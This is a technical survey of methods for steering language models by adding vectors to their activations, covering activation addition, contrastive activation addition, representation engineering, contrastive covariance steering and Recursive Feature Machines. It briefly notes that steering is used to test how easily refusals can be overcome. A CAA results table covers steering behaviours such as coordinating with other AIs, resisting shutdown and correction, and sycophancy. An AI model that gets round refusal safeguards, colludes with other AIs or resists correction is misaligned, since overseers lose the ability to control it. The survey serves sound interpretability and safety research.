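# Comparing methods for steering neural networks through their internal representations

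## What it means to steer a network through its activations

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network produces by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. It doesn't change the weights, which are the parameters set by training. Typically, a researcher picks a concept, such as a cheerful mood or the refusal of dangerous requests, looks for a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it inside the network, and adds that vector to the network's intermediate results. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the opening words "I hate you because". The unaltered model continued with an insult, but when they added a vector for love partway through the computation, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

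Steering networks through their activations is an older idea than chatbots. Researchers had found that shifting an image generator's internal values along one derived direction makes a generated face smile. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) also count the "sentiment neuron" of 2017 as a forerunner. This was a single unit in a text model, and holding its value fixed pushed the generated text towards a chosen sentiment. Researchers now steer language models to reduce toxic language, to make answers more truthful, or to find out how easily a model's refusals can be overcome. Some writers also use "steering" for prompting, as *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) points out, but in the narrower sense the word covers only changes to activations.

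### How text becomes activations

Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. These lists pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's list separately. After the last block, the model compares the last token's list with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, converts the resulting scores into probabilities and samples the next token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner and colleagues steered,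 each list has 1,600 numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. If x is the stream before a layer and f(x) is what the layer computes from it, the stream afterwards is x + f(x). The stream at any depth therefore equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. What a layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

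This is why the residual stream is the usual place to steer. A vector added partway through the network acts like the output of one extra layer, and every later layer computes from the sum. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that repeating the addition at each new token can influence the whole response. Elhage and colleagues also observed that rotating the entire space, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no special reason for any single number in the vector to mean something by itself, so it makes sense to look for concepts in directions, which are combinations of many numbers.

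### Concepts as directions

The reason to expect an intelligible result from adding a vector is the linear representation hypothesis. This is the conjecture that a network represents high-level concepts, such as French versus English or male versus female, as directions in its space of activations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three different claims under the one name:

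- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along a common line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can detect the concept. A probe is a small model trained to predict from activations whether a concept is present, and a linear one does so from a weighted sum of the numbers.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

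Steering depends on the intervention claim, but much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from probes, which can succeed on information that the network never uses to produce its output. Park and colleagues proved that the claims are connected under certain conditions. If a concept has a vector in their sense, adding more of that vector steadily raises the probability of the concept. It doesn't change the probability of any concept that can vary independently of the target, as language and gender can. However, their proof applies to the final representation, just before the model scores the next token. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers, a mismatch that nobody has yet explained.

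In its strong form, the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are linear directions. This is false, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form is that only some features are linear directions, which is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues want every such claim to specify a model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time when stones were labelled black or white, but accuracy reached 99% when the same stones were labelled "mine" or "yours".

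Steering requires much less than the strong form. Ostermann and colleagues argue that it needs only approximate linear structure that is stable enough at the point of intervention for an added vector to have a predictable effect. That seems right, but whether this condition holds has to be tested for each concept.

A second difficulty remains even where concepts are linear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the hypothesis as a sum,

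h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … ,

where h(x) is the activation for a text x, each w is the direction of one feature, and each ρ is the degree to which the text has that feature. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, which is what the term superposition refers to, some of the directions must overlap, and a push along one is also a partial push along others. Overlap also makes the right direction harder to find. As *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explains, a vector estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other features that happened to occur alongside the target.

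### The basic push

The standard intervention is a single addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient, a number that scales the vector. A positive coefficient moves the activation towards the concept and a negative one moves it away.

In a toy network whose activations have only two numbers, let the activation be h = (3, 1), the concept's direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and the coefficient α = 2. Then αv = (1.2, 1.6), and the new activation is h' = h + αv = (4.2, 2.6). Under the linear hypothesis, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes it, the strength of a concept corresponds to the size of the activation's projection on the concept's direction. Because v has length 1, the projection is the sum of the products of matching entries. Steering raises it from 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 to 4.2 ×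 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 4.6, an increase of 2, which equals the coefficient.

Steering along v can also affect other concepts, depending on their directions. A concept along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, has a projection of 1.8 both before and after steering. A concept along (1, 0) overlaps with v, so its projection unintentionally rises from 3 to 4.2. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch and skew a real model's final representation space without changing any predicted probability, provided the vectors that stand for output words are changed to match. This transformation does not preserve ordinary angles, so a right angle between two vectors does not guarantee that the concepts are independent.

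The coefficient alone also doesn't determine how far a method moves the activation, because the distance depends on the length of v too. If v were five times as long, α = 2 would move the activation five times as far. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) gives −1 to 1 as the typical range, whereas Turner and colleagues mention magnitudes of up to about 15. We can't tell from these ranges alone which method moved the activation farther.

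### Finding the vector and applying it

Every steering method needs a way to find the vector and a way to apply it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) separates them by varying the extraction method while keeping the example data and the formula h + αv the same. Without a control like this, a difference in results between two published methods might come from the vector, the layer, the coefficient or the prompts. The study lists 14 settings that an experimenter has to choose.

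To find a vector, the experimenter usually records the activations for two sets of texts, one that expresses the concept and one that does not, and runs an algorithm that identifies what separates the two sets of activations. The main families of methods differ in that algorithm.

- **Average differences:** difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it, and activation addition steers with a difference of this kind, taken from one contrasting pair of prompts or averaged over many (contrastive activation addition, or CAA).
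- **Linear probes:** the experimenter trains a classifier or regression to predict the concept from the activations and uses its learned weights as the vector.
- **Kernel machines that learn features:** the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) alternates between fitting a predictor based on similarities between examples and learning which input directions matter to it, and the vector comes from the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix that shows the directions to which the predictor is most sensitive.
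- **Sparse autoencoders (SAEs):** a separate network learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and the experimenter steers with the dictionary entry that best matches the concept.
- **Gradient training:** an optimiser adjusts the vector itself, or a slightly richer intervention, until the steered model produces the wanted text.

Applying the vector requires choosing the layers and tokens at which to add it, and the coefficient to multiply it by. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers usually try a fixed set of coefficients and keep the one whose outputs people, or another language model, rate highest. Some other interventions rotate the activation towards the concept without changing its length, while others vary the steering strength from token to token.

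### Prompting and fine-tuning as yardsticks

Prompting and fine-tuning can also make a model cheerful. Prompting changes the input, for example by asking for a cheerful reply. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes either all of the weights or a small added set, as in the popular method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Steering changes the activations and leaves the input and weights as they are. Ostermann and colleagues compare the weights to a landscape and a run of the model to a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way. In their view, fine-tuning suits changes that should be global and lasting, prompting suits quick experiments, and steering suits temporary or conditional changes, since an experimenter can switch it off at once.

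The two older methods, prompting and fine-tuning, are the baselines because people already use them for the same purposes and because they are hard to beat. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark on two small open models, found that prompting outperformed every existing steering method, with fine-tuning second. Some newer steering methods have since passed prompting on AxBench's score, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that their higher scores came with more damage elsewhere.

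Saving memory is a fairly weak argument for steering, because prompts use little memory to begin with. Wu (2025) calculated in *On representation steering* that, for a model of about seven billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token instruction adds roughly 2.5% to the memory the context takes up, while a steering vector adds 0.02%. Control is a better argument, since a prompt has no setting that makes a behaviour slightly stronger, and a hostile user can write text that overrides it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that steering through activations may bring out combinations of abilities that no prompt would.

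### Strength, side effects and quality

Comparing methods fairly takes three measurements.

Steering strength is how far the generated text moves towards the target concept or behaviour, which is distinct from the size of the coefficient. Yang and colleagues measure it by having a language model grade each response 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clear.

A side effect is any unintended change that steering causes, such as lower accuracy on an unrelated task. Experimenters measure it by running the steered and unsteered models on the same questions and taking the difference in their scores. Yang and colleagues measure side effects on general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, among other things.

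Output quality is how fluent the steered text is and how well it still answers the request. Yang and colleagues class a loss of fluency or relevance as a side effect, but keeping quality separate is useful because it concerns the text that the steering was meant to improve. A method can also score well on quality while making the model worse at tasks that nobody checked.

Suppose someone steers a cooking assistant towards the topic of the sea and asks how long to boil an egg. With a small coefficient, the assistant replies, "About nine minutes, in water as lively as a choppy bay," which answers the question and evokes the sea. With a coefficient four times as large, it replies, "The sea the waves salt the sea, the tide, the sea." This reply gets full marks for steering strength because the concept is obvious, but it fails on output quality because it is neither fluent nor an answer. If the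 larger coefficient also lowers the assistant's score on a school arithmetic test from 80% to 55%, that loss is a side effect, which the experimenter would miss by looking only at replies about eggs.

Real methods show a milder form of the same tension. Yang and colleagues found that for methods with an adjustable coefficient, side effects generally grow with steering strength. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on the operating point, meaning the layer and coefficient at which the experimenter tests each method. One method may appear to have fewer side effects than another only because the experimenter applied it less strongly.

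## Activation addition: vectors from average differences

The way to get a steering vector with the least compute is to subtract one set of activations from another. Researchers compare most later methods, including Recursive Feature Machines, against this baseline, so its weaknesses affect every comparison that follows.

### One pair of prompts

In its original form, activation addition needs two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Turner and colleagues proceed as follows:

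1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream where it enters a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second record from the first, token position by token position.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient c.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, add the scaled difference to the activations at the front of the prompt, and let the model finish.

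For each position this gives h' = h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts. If each of those prompts has four tokens, the addition changes four positions of the user's prompt and affects later tokens only through the attention layers.

Finding a vector takes two runs of the model and no training, so any machine that can run the model can also steer it. Most of the work is choosing the prompts, the layer and the coefficient. Turner and colleagues usually searched coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers 6 to 24 of GPT-2-XL. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

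Adding a "weddings" vector has a different effect from putting the word "weddings" in the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the two using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994 on unrelated ones, so it improved predictions on the first and barely changed them on the second. Putting the word in front of each sentence gave 0.890 and 1.132, so it made the model noticeably worse at predicting unrelated text. They also tried adding the difference between the starting embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, in place of the difference between the activations at that layer. The completions became barely angrier. Most of the vector's useful content therefore comes from what the model computes in the layers before the addition.

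The method also works on a standard task. Given the opening of a negative film review, unsteered Llama 3 8B wrote a positive continuation 42% of the time. Adding the love-minus-hate vector raised this to 67%, but the text became less natural. Its perplexity under a separate model, a rough measure of fluency, rose from 6.1 to 15.2.

Some prompt pairs fail. "Love" minus "Hate" had worked, but "Love" minus a blank prompt left the reply to "I hate you because" as hostile as before. A pair intended to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced gibberish. Turner and colleagues also picked the most compelling of three completions for their printed demonstrations, so these examples are weak evidence of how often a vector works. With a single pair, the vector contains every difference between the two prompts, and the procedure does not separate the intended difference from the rest.

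### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) deals with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that others often cite under its first author's earlier surname, Rimsky, built the pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang, and offers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". Both members of a pair contain the whole question and both options, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end. The vector for layer L is

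v = (1/N) Σ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)],

where N is the number of pairs, pᵢ is a question, cᵢ⁺ is the letter of the answer that displays the behaviour, cᵢ⁻ is the other letter, and a is the activation at the position of that letter.

When Panickssery and colleagues chose an answer letter for the model and let it continue, it justified that answer. The activation at the letter thus reflects the choice as well as the character "A" or "B", so it can carry information about something like sycophancy. To steer the model, they add the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

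There were between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours. Computing a vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on the same questions took ten minutes on two. The table gives the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer displaying each behaviour, averaged over 50 new questions. "Prompt" means a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the behaviour.

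| Behaviour | Unsteered | CAA | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accepting shutdown (the paper's label is "Survival Instinct") | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
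| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering alone beat the prompt on four behaviours and lost on three, and combining the two was best on five. The most important exception is sycophancy, where adding the vector lowered the score slightly, to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the score further, to 0.56. Panickssery and colleagues concede that a longer search might have found better prompts.

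Answering in free text is a harder test than choosing a letter. GPT-4 graded the 7B model's free-text answers for each behaviour on a ten-point scale. CAA raised acceptance of correction from 2.8 to 4.7 but left refusal unchanged at 4.62. Fine-tuning with unoptimised settings had a larger effect than CAA on five of the seven behaviours. It failed on sycophancy, lowering the score from 0.58 to zero, while CAA raised it to 1.26. On general-knowledge questions, CAA lowered the 13B model's average probability of a correct answer by at most 0.06.

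### A principal component instead of an average

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also start from differences, but instead of averaging them they compute the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. To find a concept such as truthfulness, they insert each example text into a template that asks the model to consider "the amount of" truthfulness in it, record the activation at the last token, then pair the recordings and subtract within each pair. For a behaviour such as honesty, they run the model with an instruction to behave that way and again with a contrasting instruction, and subtract those activations.

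Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The examples need no labels, since a difference and its negative contribute equally to the variation. For the same reason, the component's sign is arbitrary, so the experimenter needs a few labelled examples to find out which direction is "more truthful".

When the differences mostly agree, the principal component and the average give nearly the same vector, but the two can point in different directions when the differences disagree. Suppose four pairs yield the differences (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0). When Zou and colleagues study a behaviour, they flip the sign of every other difference before computing the principal component, which brings the average to about zero. The component then depends on the mean squared size along each axis, here 4 and 1, so it lies along the first axis, as the average does. If the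 second coordinates were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the average would still be (2, 0), but the mean squares would be 4 and 9. The principal component would then lie along the second axis, where two of the original differences are positive and two are negative.

The component is therefore the riskier choice if the examples vary a lot in some respect other than the concept. Zou and colleagues caution that a direction that is good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it. They also tried computing a new vector for each input by running it under two contrasting prompts and taking the difference. This gave significantly stronger control than a fixed vector, but the extra runs slow down every reply.

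### What else gets into the average

Averaging removes differences that vary at random from pair to pair. It doesn't remove differences that consistently accompany the concept. Suppose someone wants a vector for cheerfulness, and 90% of the cheerful texts are recipes, compared with 20% of the neutral ones. If being cheerful adds a vector w to the activation and being a recipe adds a vector t, then the difference between the averages is

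v = w + (0.9 − 0.2)t = w + 0.7t.

If t is three times as long as w, more than two thirds of the push goes towards recipes. Collecting ten times as many texts in the same proportions does not change the 0.7. A model steered with this vector may become more cheerful, but it will also tend to mention food.

The usual way to keep unrelated differences out of the vector is to match the pairs closely. In CAA, both members of a pair contain the same question, so its topic cancels. The answer letter differs within each pair, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. If the answer displaying the behaviour were always "(A)", the vector would include the difference between the letters. Averaging over pairs cancels this difference only if that answer is "(A)" about as often as "(B)". Pairs of whole passages are harder to match because they can also differ systematically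 in style, formatting or length.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the damage from a dominant topic by deliberately introducing one. They took ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark and sorted the training instructions into five topics by clustering their activations. They then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

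Their unprojected vector was the average activation for the concept minus the average over all the classes in the data. With the natural mix it scored 0.565 on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. With the skewed set it scored 0.306, which is 46% lower. It had largely become a vector for the planted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to that topic's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

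Xenos and colleagues knew which topic they had planted, and when they deleted its direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583. Most experimenters don't have that knowledge. Contrastive Covariance Steering, Xenos and colleagues' own method, receives no topic labels and scored 0.543 on the skewed data. That is 88% of its score on the natural mix and closes most of the gap between the contaminated vector and the one with the topic deleted. The vector it produced had a similarity of 0.071 to the topic direction.

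### Removing the confound by projection

Contrastive Covariance Steering uses the other concepts in the data set to identify which directions are specific to the target. If recipes appear in the examples for many concepts, activations for those concepts will spread out along the recipe direction, and the method treats that direction as probably not specific to the target.

Let μ_c be the average activation for concept c and μ_G the average of all these averages. The starting point is the target's displacement from the common centre, δ = μ_t − μ_G. For each concept, the method computes a scatter matrix,

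S_c = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the activations h of that concept.

For any direction w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance of the concept's activations from the common centre along w. It is large if the examples vary a lot in that direction, or if they all sit far to one side. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the target:

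A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts).

The weight r sets how severely the method penalises directions that other concepts share. The k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues span the subspace in which the target stands out most from the rest. If W is the matrix with these eigenvectors as columns, the steering vector is

v = WWᵀδ,

which is the part of the displacement that lies inside the subspace. The solution is "closed-form" in the sense that one standard matrix calculation gives the answer, with no training by gradient descent.

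In a two-dimensional example, the first axis is the concept, the second is a topic, and the scatter matrices have no cross terms. Along the concept axis, the target's scatter is 4 and the average of the others is 0.5. Along the topic axis, they are 9 and 10. Ordinary PCA on the target's activations would pick the topic axis first, since 9 is more than 4. With r = 1, the contrastive scores are 3.5 for the concept and −1 for the topic, so with k = 1 the method keeps only the concept axis. A displacement of (1.5, 1) then becomes the steering vector (1.5, 0).

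The method can only remove variation that also occurs in the other concepts' examples. If the target's examples are all unusually long and the other concepts' examples are all of one ordinary length, length is indistinguishable from a feature of the target, so the projection keeps it. The method needs labelled examples of several concepts, though not very many. Xenos and colleagues got most of the benefit from 5 to 10 other concepts, and the score peaked at 20. With very few examples per concept, the scatter estimates become unreliable.

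### Three models, four benchmarks

Xenos and colleagues compared their vectors with six other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The four benchmarks cover different kinds of target:

- **AxBench:** 50 concepts, mostly topics and features of text. The score combines ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency and runs from 0 to 2.
- **Personality:** the Big Five traits, on a scale of 0 to 100.
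- **Emotion:** seven emotions, such as anger and surprise, on the same scale.
- **TruthfulQA:** questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers times the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100.

For personality and emotion, the score is the strongest expression that a method reached while fluency and relevance both stayed above 85 out of 100. These are the results for Gemma:

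| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Average difference (CAA) | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal component in the style of Zou and colleagues | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

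Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each number in the activation so that activations for neutral text resemble those for the target. It was often the closest competitor.

Contrastive Covariance Steering beat every other steering method on all four benchmarks and all three models. On AxBench, it led the plain average difference by 75% to 151%. Human raters ranked five of the conditions in the same order as the language model grader. Some of its leads were small, such as 83.1 against 82.9 for Linear-AcT on personality with Llama. The principal component did worse than the average difference on personality and emotion in all three models, which fits the earlier point that unrelated variation affects it more.

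Prompting still scored highest on AxBench with every model, at 0.97 to 1.05 against 0.78 to 0.86 for the projected vector. The prompt was a single fixed sentence telling the model to focus on the concept throughout its responses. If that is enough, an experimenter who wants a model to mention a topic has little reason to intervene on its activations. The projected vectors beat prompting on the other three benchmarks, though by only half a point on personality with Qwen (86.3 against 85.8). It's hard to say how much these leads would shrink against a carefully written prompt.

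Part of the advantage over other steering methods comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, while the average difference has no such settings. A single default, k = 32 and r = 1, still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench with Gemma, the default scored 0.70, compared with 0.84 after tuning and 0.48 for CAA. For every method, Xenos and colleagues used the coefficient that scored best, so all the steering results are somewhat optimistic.

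The projected vector's lead also depends on how much damage to the text is acceptable. With no quality requirement, it improved on the unsteered AxBench score by 404% on average, compared with 198% for the nearest competitor. When Xenos and colleagues required fluency and relevance of at least 1.6 out of 2, the improvements fell to 91% and 87%, and only 11 of the 50 concepts had usable results for every method. On personality, Linear-AcT overtook the projected vector when the quality threshold rose from 85 to 90, though Linear-AcT had no usable setting for one trait on Gemma. The projection's biggest gains therefore come with readable but somewhat impaired text.

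Projecting the ordinary CAA vector raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36, so the filter helps even without measuring from the common centre. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen, the share of replies that both expressed the concept and were at least passably fluent fell from 93% to 80% with the projected vector, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with CAA. The prompted model stayed fluent but gradually dropped the concept, while the model with the projected vector kept the concept but lost some fluency.

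### Why the same vector works on one input and fails on another

All of these scores are averages over many inputs, so they can hide large differences between inputs. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues tested CAA more thoroughly than its inventors had. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), a post Tan co-wrote, summarises the findings. A vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and for some concepts incidental biases explained a substantial part of this variation. Many behaviours didn't respond to steering at any layer or coefficient. Some were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. However, vectors that worked in the setting they came from tended to work in others too, so a small trial can show whether a vector is worth using.

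*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. For a given coefficient, it shifts the projection by the same amount for every request, so the effect can vary. If the model starts refusing when the projection on the refusal direction reaches 4, adding 2 has no visible effect on a request that starts at 0, but it turns an answer into a refusal for one that starts at 3.

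Other failures come from the vector itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond reliably to steering.

Agreement among the training differences is the more useful predictor in practice of whether steering will work. Each pair gives its own difference, and the steering vector is their average. Steering tends to work when the individual differences point in similar directions, so that each has a high cosine similarity to the average. If they point in many directions, the average describes few of the inputs well. In the earlier example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) have the same average as (2, 3) and (2, −3), but the first two each have a cosine similarity of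 0.89 to it, while the second two each have only 0.55.

The other predictor is how well the vector separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. Braun projected both groups onto the line along the vector and found that behaviours were easier to steer when the groups formed distinct clusters than when they overlapped. An experimenter can check both predictors before generating any steered text, using the activations already recorded to build the vector.

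Braun concludes that CAA is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. Rewording the training prompts didn't help much. Seven types of prompt produced vectors with clearly different directions, but the vectors performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from how the model represents the behaviour than from the wording of the prompts.

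The AxBench results suggest that at least some concepts that look unsteerable have a usable direction that the plain average missed. Xenos and colleagues list the coefficient that worked best for each concept, as a fraction of the activation's length. With CAA on Llama, the best coefficient for 16 of the 50 concepts was 0.1, the smallest they tried above zero, so no stronger push gave a higher score. With the projected vector, on the same model and data, 0.1 was best for only one concept, punctuation marks, and every other concept did best at 0.3 or above. These concepts are mostly topics, though, and the same may not hold for behaviours such as sycophancy.

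Braun's agreement measure might not detect such a vector. If every positive example is longer than its negative partner, the differences all share a component for length, which makes them agree more closely. High agreement shows that the pairs have something in common, but the experimenter still has to check whether it is the intended concept.

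## Kernel machines that learn features: the Recursive Feature Machine

The difference between the average activations of two sets of texts includes every feature that differs on average, even features that do little to distinguish one text from another. The alternative is to train a predictor to detect the concept from the activations, then steer in the direction that changes its prediction fastest. Linear probes are the simplest such predictors. The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) uses a more flexible predictor but still produces a single vector.

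### Probe weights as steering vectors

A linear probe assigns each activation h a score

s = wᵀh + b,

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation and b is a constant. For linear regression, the experimenter labels texts with the concept 1 and the rest 0, and finds the weights that minimise the squared gap between score and label. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and finds the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. Both need a penalty on large weights when an activation has thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred texts. Without one, countless different sets of weights would fit the labels perfectly.

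As Davarmanesh and colleagues describe, one steers with a probe by rescaling w to length 1 and adding a multiple of it to the activations. Among changes of a given length, one along w raises the probe's score most, but it doesn't necessarily have the largest effect on the model's text.

Probes don't need matched pairs, and linear regression also accepts graded labels such as star ratings. The main limitation is that a linear score rises at the same rate everywhere. For example, if a text is ironic when its wording and attitude disagree, whichever of the two is positive, then no weighted sum of wording and attitude can separate ironic texts from sincere ones.

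### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression can handle the irony case, because it predicts from similarities between examples instead of from one set of weights. The prediction for a new activation x is

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training activations and the kernel k measures the similarity of two activations. With the kernels that concern us here, k is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The coefficients come from solving one set of linear equations, (K + λI)α = y. Here K is the table of similarities between training examples, y is the list of labels, and λ is the ridge penalty, which keeps the coefficients from chasing noise.

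For example, if two training examples have labels 1 and 0 and a similarity of 0.5, the equations with no penalty give α₁ = 1.33 and α₂ = −0.67. A new activation with a similarity of 0.8 to the first example and 0.4 to the second gets the prediction 1.33 × 0.8 − 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.8. The prediction is close to 1 because the activation is close to the positive example.

*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) derives the formula from linear regression on an expanded list of features, such as all squares and products of the original numbers. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that list would have about 8.4 million entries. The prediction depends only on the dot products of these lists. With suitable scaling, the dot product of two expanded lists is the square of the dot product of the original activations, so the computer never has to build the long lists.

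An ordinary kernel treats all directions alike, so two cheerful texts with different topics, lengths and formats look dissimilar, even though none of those differences affects the label. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) notes that kernel methods can provably need more data than methods that learn which features matter, such as neural networks.

### The RFM loop

RFM gives a kernel machine a way to learn which features matter. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues introduced it in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). The central object is a square matrix M, with one row and one column for each number in the activation, which determines how much a difference in each direction counts. M starts as the identity matrix, so at first every direction counts equally. For one concept and one layer, the procedure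 is:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of training activations with the Laplace kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−γ d(x, z)), where d(x, z) = √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
2. Solve the ridge equations to get the predictor f.
3. At each training activation xᵢ, compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), the list of slopes that shows how fast the prediction changes as each number in the activation changes.
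4. Form the average gradient outer product (AGOP), G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
5. Set M = G and go back to step 1 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Take the eigenvector of the final G with the largest eigenvalue, and choose its sign.

Each diagonal entry of the AGOP is the average squared slope for one number in the activation. Pasternak describes this average as the feature's importance. The other entries measure whether the slopes for two numbers tend to rise and fall together. If changing a number never changes the prediction, its row and column are all zeros, and it has no effect in the next round.

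For example, two activations that differ by (1, 5) are √26 ≈ 5.1 apart when M is the identity matrix. If the first fit shows that the second coordinate hardly affects the prediction and M becomes diag(1, 0.01), the distance falls to √1.25 ≈ 1.1. The next predictor treats the two examples as near neighbours, so each helps to predict the other's label.

For any unit vector u, uᵀGu is the average squared slope of the prediction along u, and the top eigenvector of G is the direction that maximizes it. A topic that varies widely but is unrelated to the label can dominate a principal component, but a well-fitted RFM would give it little weight.

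As with a principal component, the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) choose the sign by projecting the training activations onto the vector and correlating the projections with the labels. If the correlation is negative, they flip the vector.

The loop has several versions. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives the update as a power of the AGOP, commonly the square root. Taking a power keeps the AGOP's eigenvectors but changes how heavily the next round weights the leading ones. Wang and colleagues use the AGOP itself. They also use the top one, three or five eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues, whereas language-model experiments usually steer with only the top one.

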